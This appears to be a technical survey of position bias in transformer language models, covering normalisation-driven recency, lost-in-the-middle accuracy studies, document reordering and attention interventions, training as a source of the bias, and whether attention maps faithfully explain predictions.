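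| Network | 16 coordinates, layer 1 | 16 coordinates, layer 3 | 64 coordinates, layer 1 | 64 coordinates, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| LayerNorm, unrelated inputs | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LayerNorm, similar inputs | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| The same with a residual path | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

"Similar inputs" have an average cosine similarity of 0.5 to roughly imitate trained embeddings, which tend to point in similar directions. Without normalisation, layer 3 almost always favours the earlier token, which is consistent with the theory of Wu and colleagues. With LayerNorm and similar inputs, layer 3 favours the later token.

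The residual path weakens this kind of recency. In the simulation, it adds back what is unique to each token, which makes neighbouring vectors less alike. In rollout, however, it creates recency by keeping a token's own content at its position.

The effect fades as the number of coordinates grows. Even with similar inputs, the value in layer 1 is 0.502 for 256 coordinates and 0.500 for 1,024. This happens because each vector matches itself too well. With unrelated inputs, a token's score for itself is the square root of the number of coordinates, while its scores for other tokens are near zero. In layer 0, the share of the tenth token's attention that goes to itself is about 86% with 16 coordinates and 99.7% with 64. With 64, hardly any averaging takes place, so neighbouring vectors have little in common.

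Real networks don't have to behave this way, because their queries and keys come from different matrices. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) studied small six-layer models with no positional encoding in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, using four tasks, such as adding numbers and reversing digits. They measured how often the nearer of two tokens had the more similar vector. Before training, this fraction was about 0.5 for the embeddings and 0.97 to 0.99 after the first layer. After training, it was 0.80 to 0.95 after that layer. Small random weights make attention nearly even, which probably explains why averaging had a much stronger effect here than in the simulation.

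A larger trained model also shows the pattern in its attention scores. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-style model with 1.5 billion parameters and no positional encoding on 20 billion tokens for *Behind RoPE*, which preceded their LayerNorm proof. In layer 1, the preference for nearby tokens was much stronger than in their simulation with unrelated inputs. The learned query and key matrices had an effect similar to making the inputs more alike. They also found that the causal mask distorts RoPE's pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, so attention scores depend on the absolute positions of two tokens as well as the distance between them.

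The same mechanism could contribute to the early recency that Rahimi and colleagues measured. Three of their four models use LayerNorm, and the fourth, Llama 3, uses RMSNorm. The proof applies to both, because it approximates LayerNorm by an operation that is identical to RMSNorm without its learned scale. But all four models also have positional encodings and were trained on text in which nearby words are useful, and either could produce recency without normalisation. Measuring the contribution of normalisation would require training otherwise identical models with and without it and comparing their early profiles.

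## Documents at the start and end of a long prompt

Position bias affects a model's answers when only one of many documents in a prompt contains the answer. In 2023, moving that document from the start of the prompt to the middle lowered one model's accuracy by 22 percentage points. Many newer models lose only a few points in this kind of test, although some still fail badly on other tasks. Experiments that change a model's attention also change its accuracy, and one of them traces part of the bias to early layers. Researchers still disagree about how much of the bias comes from architecture and how much from training.

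### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave language models real Google search questions together with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the rest were on related subjects. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list and counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer. These are the accuracies, in percent, for 2,655 questions with 20 passages each:

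| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages. This became known as the lost-in-the-middle effect, a U-shaped pattern in which accuracy is higher when the answer is near the start or end of the prompt than in the middle. The size of the effect already varied between models, with a gap between the best and worst positions of 22.0 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo but only 4.2 for Claude-1.3 and 4.5 for MPT-30B-Instruct.

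The question came after the passages, so the causal mask kept it from influencing the passages' vectors. To test whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the material. In a simpler task, looking up a random key in a list of 300 pairs, the lowest accuracy of a long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo was 45.6% when the prompt gave the key to look up only after the list. When the prompt gave it both before and after the list, the model made no errors. The same change hardly affected the U shape for passages, so putting the question after the passages can't be the main reason for that shape.

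Position bias also varied with model size. The Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters was biased only towards the end of the prompt, while the models with 13 and 70 billion were biased towards both ends. All three have a causal mask, a residual path and RoPE. These features may produce U-shaped influence, as the rollout theories predict, but they don't determine the shape of the accuracy curve by themselves.

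### Newer models and longer prompts

Li and colleagues repeated the 20-document test with newer models, using 500 questions per language and the same five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. The gaps were somewhat larger in Arabic, where DeepSeek-V4's was 6.2 points. They describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune to position bias.

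A gap of 2.1 points corresponds to about ten of the 500 questions. The gap is the highest of five accuracies minus the lowest, so chance alone would usually make it greater than zero. The results for the largest models are therefore compatible with a very small effect or none in English. The questions differ from those of 2023, so the gaps can be compared only roughly.

Other tasks still produce large failures. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) covers nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi k2.5, on school mathematics problems placed in 8,000 tokens of filler. It reports an accuracy of 40% for Kimi k2.5, 22% for MiMo-v2-Flash and 4% for a Qwen model when the problem was in the middle. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 percentage points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. Each condition had just 50 problems,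 but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment moved the task, whereas Liu and colleagues always left the question at the end. A model may therefore fail because it doesn't treat the buried problem as the question to answer.

Where in a long document models are most accurate depends on the task. According to *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for long documents, accuracy on questions about words and paragraphs is highest at the start and end of the document, but most models are best at filling in missing sentences in the middle. *MGAL* attributes this to the fact that opening and closing sentences often resemble one another, while those in the middle contain concrete facts that link them to their neighbours.

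Length also changes the pattern. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, measured a prompt's length as a fraction of the model's context window, the longest input it accepts. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens on four sets of 100 short logic and tracking problems. The relevant text stood first, in the middle or last, with irrelevant text around it. They defined the biases by accuracy:

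primacy = acc(first) − acc(middle)

recency = acc(last) − acc(middle)

Primacy and recency were both positive on average in prompts that filled up to about half of the context window. In longer prompts, primacy fell steeply while recency stayed roughly constant. For questions that only required finding a fact, primacy dropped below zero, meaning that models did worse with the relevant text first than in the middle. When the window was full, Llama-3-70B did best with the relevant text last, second best with it in the middle, and worst with it first.

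A study that tests only very long prompts can therefore miss the U shape even in a model that has it at shorter lengths. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, likewise found that models mostly favoured recent text and often did better with text in the middle than at the start. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) still describes recency bias as usually stronger than primacy bias in large models. The causal mask and the number of layers stay the same as a prompt grows, so they can't by themselves explain why primacy bias fades. Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the U shape from short training texts, but they did not test this.

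Their design also pairs each reasoning problem with a question about one of the facts it requires, which separates finding a fact from reasoning with it. Llama-3.1-70B solved 76% of the reasoning problems when it answered the factual question correctly and 42% when it did not. When models answered the factual question correctly, their accuracy on the reasoning problem depended much less on position, and hardly at all for Mistral-Small-24B. Position therefore seems to affect mainly whether a model finds the information. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not supply the missing fact and test the model again.

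### Attention to a set of documents

If models often miss documents in the middle, uneven attention may be one reason. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention the question's tokens gave to each document, averaged over the document's tokens. In all ten models they studied, the first and last documents received more attention than those in between.

Yi and colleagues then removed the punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that 20 documents ran together into one block of text. The U shape disappeared even though the same material was still at the start and end, so the pattern must depend on something other than distance from the ends. They conclude that the models identify the documents as a set and favour the first and last ones.

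This conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. Removing labels and punctuation makes document boundaries harder to recognise, but it also removes tokens that attract attention in their own right, such as periods, and produces text unlike most of a model's training data. Removing only the labels, or replacing their numbers with random ones, would help separate these effects. The result also covers only attention, so it doesn't show whether accuracy became independent of position.

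In the first layer, the document labels may matter more than the document set. Most of the ten models use RoPE, so their layer-0 heads can single out the first document in every prompt only by its distance to the question or by tokens that are always there, such as the "1" in its label. The same is true of BOS in Llama. The kernels in GPT-2's first layer give no reason to expect a preference for a distant first document either.

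### Reordering the documents

Yi and colleagues used the attention pattern to order the documents in a prompt without changing the model. They first measured the model's average attention to each document position, for which about 400 example prompts were enough. For each new question, they put the document that the search system ranked highest in the position with the most attention, the second in the position with the next most, and so on.

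They tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, with five retrieved documents per question. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models and the average of all ten:

| Model | Random order | Most relevant last | Order from attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 41.41 | 40.91 | 41.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.47 | 38.90 | 42.17 |
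| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.62 | 43.56 | 44.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.32 | 54.64 | 54.55 |
| Average of ten models | 42.57 | 43.55 | 44.72 |

The gain over random order ranges from 0.15 points for InternLM3 to 3.52 points for the smallest Qwen model. Putting the most relevant document last, next to the question, achieves almost half of the average gain, and nearly 90% of it on a second dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Average accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 32.75% in random order, 34.50% with the most relevant document last and 34.72% with the attention-based order. Putting the top documents at both ends did slightly worse than random order, at 32.10%. On this dataset, most of the benefit seems to come from having the most relevant document close to the question.

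The choice of layer matters for the question of origins. When Yi and colleagues took the profile from the shallowest layers, the resulting order gave higher accuracy than when they took it from deeper ones. They infer that a model's positional preference arises early. Their explanation splits the attention at position p in layer l into two parts:

attention = f(p) + content part

The function f describes the positional preference and is the same in every layer. The content part varies more in deeper layers, so f is easiest to see in shallow layers. The theory assumes both that f is U-shaped and that content matters more with depth, so it can't explain either.

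The attention profile from layer 0 could identify good places for documents even if the preference in layer 0 has no effect on the answer. For example, labels such as "Document [1]" might attract attention separately in layers 0 and 15, with only the attention in layer 15 affecting the answer. Removing the preference in layer 0 would then leave the answer unchanged. Reordering the documents can't show which layer is responsible, because it changes the input to both.

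A smaller test with two relevant documents and one irrelevant one has the same limitation. Of the six possible orders, those in which the relevant documents received the most attention led to better answers. But reordering the documents changed both their positions and the attention they received, so this test doesn't show that attention caused the improvement.

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found no reliable benefit from a similar method in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system adds documents to the prompt. They first ran a controlled test with one relevant passage and four harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy varied from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on where the relevant passage was placed, and other models varied by up to about 5 points. They then took the five passages ranked highest by a real search system and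 put the top-ranked ones where the model had done best. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 71.0% in random order, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 74.3%, compared with 74.6%. None of the orders they tried differed significantly from random.

Their explanation is that the best positions for relevant passages also strengthen misleading ones. They gave a model one irrelevant passage and defined its distracting effect as the probability that the model would answer from it instead of declining. In prompts with five passages, a strongly distracting passage had an effect of 36 to 44% in first or last position and 28 to 34% in between. For more than 60% of questions, the top ten results from the stronger search systems included at least one strongly distracting passage. Moving the top-ranked passages to the ends can therefore strengthen both relevant and misleading passages.

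The two studies differ in their questions, their search systems and how they choose good positions for documents, and any of these differences could explain why their results differ. Cuconasu and colleagues used 1,500 simpler factual questions and tested for significance, while Yi and colleagues report accuracies without margins of error. In both studies, the order of five retrieved documents makes a difference of a few points at most, far less than the 22 points reported in 2023.

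### Subtracting positional attention

Changing the attention directly, while the documents stay where they are, comes closer to a causal test. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, did this in two models of 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Tulu. They assumed that the attention a document receives is a sum:

attention(document, k) = relevance(document) + bias(k) + noise

Here k is the document's place in the list. Putting the same dummy document in each place and measuring the attention it receives gives an estimate of the bias. Subtracting the dummy's attention from that of the real document at the same place gives an estimate of the real document's relevance, up to a constant.

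Suppose the first document gets an average attention weight of 0.00040 per token, and the dummy gets 0.00035 in the same position. A relevant document in the middle gets 0.00020, and the dummy gets 0.00010 there. Subtracting the dummy's weight gives a relevance estimate of 0.00005 for the first document and 0.00010 for the middle one, so the middle document ranks higher even though the first gets twice as much attention. In prompts with 20 documents and the answer in the middle, the corrected values ranked the right document among the top three in 68% of cases, compared with 21% for the original attention. The model's attention thus contains information about relevance that the positional preference hides.

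Hsieh and colleagues then changed the attention while the model was answering. In the last 16 of 32 layers, they kept the total attention to the documents constant and divided it among them in proportion to

exp(relevance / t), with t = 0.00005

They left the early layers alone because changes there could make the output unstable. This table gives the accuracy before and after, in percent, with 20 documents:

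| Model and dataset | Answer in 1st document | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Natural Questions | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Tulu, Natural Questions | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

Documents in the middle gain 8 to 15 points. The input is unchanged, so this is good evidence that attention in the later layers affects whether the model uses a document.

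It is weaker evidence that the improvement comes from removing position bias. The exponential also exaggerates differences in relevance. In the example above, it gives the middle document 2.7 times as much attention as the first, although its estimated relevance is only twice as high. If their estimated relevance differed by 0.0002, the ratio would be about 55. If the method only removed a preference for the ends, results for documents at the ends should get worse or stay the same, as they do for the first document with Vicuna on Natural Questions. They improve in most other cases, and Tulu's largest gain on Natural Questions is for the last document. Stronger attention to whatever seems relevant probably explains part of the benefit. Testing the exponential without the subtraction would show how much.

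The intervention doesn't show where the bias begins either. Hsieh and colleagues don't determine its root cause, but they mention training text, architecture and the optimisation process as possibilities.

### Changing the mask in early layers

In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) changed early layers and observed the effect in later ones. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 random key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. In layers 15 to 20, attention to the correct pair was high when the pair was near the start or end of the list and low when it was in the middle. Accuracy followed the same pattern.

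They then altered the causal mask only in layers up to 8, so that the tokens of the correct pair could attend to one another and to the first token of the prompt, but to no other earlier tokens. Attention to the pair in layers 15 to 20 and accuracy both increased wherever the pair appeared in the list. For pairs in the middle of the list, attention rose almost to the level for pairs at the start. The mask in layers 15 to 20 was unchanged, so the effect must have reached them through the residual stream. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that early layers can affect answers through position.

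Yu and colleagues interpret the change as making the pair look as if it came first. But the altered mask also keeps information from other pairs out of this pair's vectors, which could make its key easier to match. The pair might also attract attention because it is isolated, since a token that attended only to itself in early layers became an attention sink in experiments by Kiya and colleagues. The method requires knowing the correct pair in advance. Isolating a wrong pair in the same way would be a useful control.

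A second experiment avoids the problem of mixing. The researchers averaged the residual stream over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens and looked for coordinates that rose or fell steadily with position. One of these in Mistral-7B is coordinate 213, whose value depends mainly on the mask. Preventing tokens 400 to 600 from attending to the tokens before them changed it sharply, while lowering their RoPE position numbers by 200 had little effect. Subtracting 0.3 from this coordinate at one pair, correct or not, in layers 15 to 20 made the model attend more to that pair than to the first pair.

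The attention formula shows how one coordinate can do this. Leaving aside normalisation and RoPE, coordinate c adds

h_c(j) · (q · w_c) / √d

to the score of position j, where h_c(j) is the coordinate's value and w_c is the matching row of the key matrix. Suppose the coordinate is 0.1 at the start and 0.7 in the middle, and (q · w_c) / √d is −2. The start then scores 1.2 higher, which makes its weight 3.3 times as large if the other parts of the two scores are equal. Halving the coordinate everywhere reduces the ratio to 1.8, and setting it to zero removes the difference.

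Yu and colleagues used this to correct for position bias. They multiplied one coordinate by a factor between −1 and 0.5, mostly in the middle layers, and only when computing the last token's query and the keys it is compared with. They left the values unchanged. On questions with 20 documents, average accuracy rose from 31.3% to 40.6% in LLaMA-2-7B, from 28.0% to 34.6% in Gemma-7B and from 59.5% to 60.9% in Mistral-7B. MMLU scores hardly changed in the models they checked.

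In the key-value task, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 63.6% at the start of the list and rose from 78.0% to 94.6% at the end. This fits the idea that the coordinate directs attention towards the start, though the model is now biased towards the end. LLaMA-2-13B's average accuracy fell from 71.0% to 53.9%. The researchers had chosen each model's coordinate by its results on 100 key-value examples, so this method did not guarantee an improvement even on the same kind of task. They add that newer models such as Qwen2.5 already do almost perfectly on such tests, which leaves little room for improvement.

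### Training as a source of the bias

A model could also prefer the ends of a prompt because its training rewarded that preference. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random words. They used two tasks from research on human memory. In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In running span, it had to repeat the last n words, with n between 1 and 7. Every running-span answer therefore included the last word, about one in seven included the seventh word from the end, and none included earlier words.

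Models trained on running span favoured recent words, as the task requires. Models trained on free recall remembered nearly everything but tended to begin with the first word of the list. When the GPT-2 models were trained on both tasks, their accuracy in free recall became U-shaped. The Llama model remained almost perfect but began its answers at either end of the list. The researchers conclude that the lost-in-the-middle effect is an adaptation to a mix of demands for recent information and for information from anywhere.

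The task's demands explain recency better than primacy. Free recall treats all words alike, and the correct answers came in random order during training, so nothing in the data favoured starting with the first word. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other kinds of network on the same task. A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, also tended to begin recall at the start of the list. T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, was equally likely to begin anywhere in the list. In their account, primacy requires both the task and an architecture that processes text in one direction.

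They also tested the role of attention sinks by disrupting every layer in which a head gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. Free recall got worse across the whole list, most of all at the first word, while performance on running span did not change significantly. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U shape disappeared. Disrupting attention at other positions caused only local damage, which supports a special role for the sink. But the main intervention disrupted whole attention layers, so the models lost more than their attention to the first token. The result links sinks to recall across the whole list but does not show that a sink favours the first word over the others.

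In large language models, the evidence that training contributes to position bias comes mostly from experiments that train models further. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes that models get too little practice with information in the middle of long texts. It reports that training Mistral-7B on synthetic questions, whose answers could be anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, greatly reduced the bias. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) argues that a model's best strategy is to favour the positions where answers appear more often during training, or to ignore order if position carries no information about the answer. Its method, tested on six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, makes accuracy vary less with the answer's position. Compared with the existing method CORD, it significantly improved accuracy at the worst position with 20 and 30 documents, but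 not average accuracy.

Such results show that training can reduce the bias, but not that training created it. A model could learn to compensate for a tendency that comes from the mask, and Chowdhury's untrained network already had U-shaped influence. It is more informative to vary where the relevant passage appears in the training texts. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) does this for search models, which turn each text into a single vector. A version of ModernBERT trained with the relevant passage at the beginning scored 0.78 when the passage was at the beginning, 0.51 in the middle and 0.41 at the end, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Training with the passage in the middle moved the peak there, with scores of 0.56, 0.73 and 0.42. When the passages were spread evenly in training, the scores were nearly equal across positions.

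Unlike ModernBERT, Qwen3-0.6B has a causal mask, but its position bias also followed its training data. In search models, then, the data can outweigh any position preference the mask creates. A comparable experiment for text generators would have to vary where useful information appears throughout pretraining, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning a finished model.

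## When attention maps and the causes of a prediction disagree

An attention map would explain a model's decision if the tokens that received the most attention also determined the output. Direct tests show only partial agreement. In a small transformer trained on number theory, the input with the largest measured effect received almost no attention in the head chosen for comparison. Raising attention to function words in four language models mostly brought no gain, although the experiment is too weak to show that attention has no effect. Gradients and ablation can't simply replace the map, because they can have position biases of their own. A method from 2025 instead explains why a head attends to a token.

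### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged the common practice of highlighting the most attended words in a text to explain a classifier's decision. Their main models were recurrent networks, not transformers. Each network read the text in both directions, produced one vector per word and combined these vectors in a single attention layer. For a yes-or-no decision, leaving out a constant, the output is

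ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ) = σ(Σₜ αₜsₜ)

Here αₜ is the attention weight of word t, hₜ is its vector and θ is a learned vector. The function σ turns the result into a probability, and sₜ = θ · hₜ is the word's score for a positive decision.

Many sets of attention weights give the same output. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights 0.5, 0 and 0.5 and the weights 0, 1 and 0 both give a weighted total of 1. The film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 words, so far more sets of weights can give the same output.

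For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed this output by a median of only 0.006.

Attention also agreed poorly with gradients. Their rank correlation was about 0.37 for film reviews, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that did not mix information between words before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspect that mixing causes the poor agreement, because each word's vector then contains information from other words. Word vectors in a transformer are also mixed in this way after the first layer.

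Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights came from a separate search for each text, not from a working model. They trained models to match the original model's outputs across all texts while using different attention weights. The training succeeded, but the resulting weights differed less from the original's than those found by the separate searches.

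They then gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On hospital notes about diabetes, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with those of an alternative model and 0.404 with equal weights. The original attention thus identified useful words, even though other maps could produce similar outputs. For some tasks, attention hardly mattered. With equal weights, the F1 score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

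Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a reader and faithful if it describes how the model reached its output. According to Kadem and Zheng, the dispute over this question later led researchers to shift from visualising attention to ablating heads.

### A transformer trained on number theory

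*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compares attention with a causal measure in a transformer small enough to study in detail. The model classifies elliptic curves, equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, by whether their rank is 0 or 1. A curve's rank describes how many independent families of solutions in fractions it has.

The model's input is a list of 128 numbers called Frobenius traces. For most primes p, the trace aₚ is p + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo p. The traces at composite positions follow from those at primes, for example a₂₂ = a₂ × a₁₁. Position 11 always holds a₁₁, so it can be useful for an attention head to favour that position in every input.

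The model has two layers with four heads each, uses no causal mask, and predicts from a CLS token. Konda trained 50 copies with different random starting weights. On average, they classified 98.7% of rank-0 curves and 99.5% of rank-1 curves correctly. In layer 0, 198 of the 200 heads across all copies gave more attention to primes than to composites. The attention map therefore correctly shows which general kind of input matters.

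It is less reliable about individual positions. Konda took pairs of curves, one of each rank, and copied the residual stream at one position from the rank-0 curve into the run on the rank-1 curve. The patching effect is

effect = (Δ_patched − Δ_rank 1) / (Δ_rank 0 − Δ_rank 1)

where Δ is the difference between the model's two output scores. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it moved the output all the way to that of the rank-0 curve. These are the averages over 200 pairs for the copy whose predictions were most typical:

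| Position | Patching effect | Attention from CLS in layer 0, head 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 17 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Attention is highest at early positions, especially 11 and 13. Position 11 receives the most attention in the table, but its effect is not among the ten largest. The largest effect is at position 31, which receives almost no attention. Three composite positions (9, 25 and 26) are also among the ten largest effects despite receiving negligible attention. Konda sees this as another case of what Jain and Wallace found.

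The mismatch is real for this head, but the attention column covers only one of the model's eight heads. The trace at position 31 must still reach CLS through attention. Another head may attend to that position, or the value vector there may be long enough to offset a small attention weight. The map also leaves out the MLPs, and in Konda's breakdown of the output score, the layer-1 MLP contributes 7.5 times as much as an average head.

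Patching one position can also understate its importance. Ten other traces in the input, from a₂₂ to a₁₂₁, depend on a₁₁, and patching a₁₁ leaves them unchanged. Only three other traces depend on a₃₁. If the model uses any of these composite traces, it can recover part of the missing information about a₁₁ more easily than about a₃₁.

The patching results also fit poorly with Konda's main finding. One neuron in the layer-1 MLP gives the traces weights that have a correlation of 0.95 with those in the Mestre-Nagao sum, a known rule for estimating rank. The sum multiplies each aₚ by log p / p, which gives a₁₁ about twice the weight of a₃₁. For these two traces, the attention map is closer to the rule than the patching effects are. The patching effects are all small, and traces vary widely from curve to curve, so an average over 200 pairs may not rank the positions reliably.

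### The same attention in success and failure

Another way to test an attention map is to check whether it differs between two outcomes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does this for prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word, comparing cases where the model avoids the word with cases where it uses it.

In the cases with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, its mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the negation whether it failed or succeeded, so this pattern alone does not explain the failures.

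These figures are averages over heads and layers, so the outcome might still be readable from an individual head.

### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention directly. They started from the premise that attention fades quickly with distance. In GPT-2, a token 80 positions back receives on average 92% less attention than one five positions back. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they group as function tokens, help carry context over such distances. If so, more attention to these tokens might help the model.

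They added a constant to the score of every function token before the softmax:

s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + δ if token j is a function token, and s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ otherwise

The same δ, between 0.1 and 2, applied in every layer and head. With δ = 2, average attention per position rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, a model with learned position vectors, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama-3.2-1B. These are increases of 16 and 24%. The table shows the largest gains and losses at any distance, in percentage points:

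| Model | Random seeds | Largest gain | Largest loss | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | 0.33 | – | No significant effect |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 2.82 (15 tokens) | 1.53 (40 tokens) | Close to zero |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | – | – | No significant effect |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | – | 5.03 (10 tokens) | Worse |

OPT-1.3B gained 1.6 points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely describes what a model does without determining it.

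The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, partly because the size of the intervention is unclear. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. If function tokens had 30% of a head's attention beforehand, their share would rise to 76%, which is far more than an increase of 16 to 24%. The increase would be that small only if they already had about 80%.

The check may have averaged over all tokens instead of only function tokens, because OPT-1.3B's starting value of 0.0113 equals the average the paper gives elsewhere for all tokens five positions back. If it did, the true shift towards function tokens was larger than reported. The check also covered only a distance of five tokens, although the main question concerns distances of 40 to 90, where the attention sink could have absorbed much of the change.

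The outcome is just as hard to interpret. Dangal and Shakya report it as percentage points of "degradation", but the only degradation they define in percent is the decline of attention with distance. They call the effects behavioural but don't define a separate measure of the model's predictions for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the table describes a change in the output.

The results for each of the two Llama models come from two random seeds, and Dangal and Shakya treat the 5.03-point loss in Llama-3.2-3B as preliminary. The loss occurred with δ = 0.1, the weakest setting, which raises the exponential of a score by only about 11%. If extra attention caused the loss, the loss would probably grow with δ.

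The intervention was also very unspecific, raising attention to every "the" and every comma in all heads, including those whose function has nothing to do with such tokens. Common words also tend to have short value vectors in BERT, so attending to them more may have little effect on a head's output. When Hsieh and colleagues instead moved attention towards documents that seemed relevant, accuracy did improve. Attention can therefore affect the output even if uniformly increasing attention to function tokens has no benefit.

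### Commas and retrieval

Dangal and Shakya also inserted new commas into the text, mainly between two content words. In GPT-2, this lowered the probability of a target word by 0.007 at a distance of 80 tokens, while inserting random words lowered it by 0.029. In Llama-3.2-3B, the target word moved up 3,294 places in the model's ranking at a distance of 50 tokens, compared with 280 places after random insertions. However, the random words were inserted at random places, so the comparison varied both the token and its place in the sentence.

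The researchers explain the contrast with the main experiment by saying that a function token matters because of the information in its vector, not because of the attention it receives. But a later position can use a comma's vector only by attending to it, directly or through other positions, so this explanation doesn't separate the information from the attention. A better test would be to insert the comma and then block attention to it.

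In a final experiment, the models read four made-up facts about people with rare names, separated by ordinary text, and then had to complete one of them. An answer counted as correct if the right name ranked above the three others, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. The table sets these results beside the decline in attention relative to a distance of five tokens:

| Distance | Llama-3.2-1B, decline in attention | Llama-3.2-1B, correct | OPT-1.3B, decline in attention | OPT-1.3B, correct |
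|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 44.9% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 36.0% |
| 50 tokens | 85.4% | 44.0% | 78.8% | 67.0% |
| 80 tokens | 89.7% | 58.5% | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Attention falls less in OPT-1.3B than in the other model, and OPT-1.3B also retrieves more facts. This is the difference that the decline in attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya say it is the opposite. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that the smaller decline causes the better retrieval.

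Within each model, attention falls but accuracy rises as the distance grows, which is better evidence for their view. Even this comparison has a flaw, because increasing the distance also moved the facts further from each other, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

### Explanation methods with position preferences

Gradients and ablation could replace attention maps if those are unreliable, but they may also favour certain positions. To test this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT on 20-token sequences with random labels, so no position could help predict the label. They applied six attribution methods and recorded which token each method ranked as most important. Without bias, each position should rank first equally often.

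The distance between the actual and the even distribution can range from 0 to 1. For random sequences of periods and commas, plain gradients had a distance of 0.53 in BERT and 0.66 in ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the first position. Integrated gradients had a distance of only 0.11 in BERT and 0.16 in ModernBERT.

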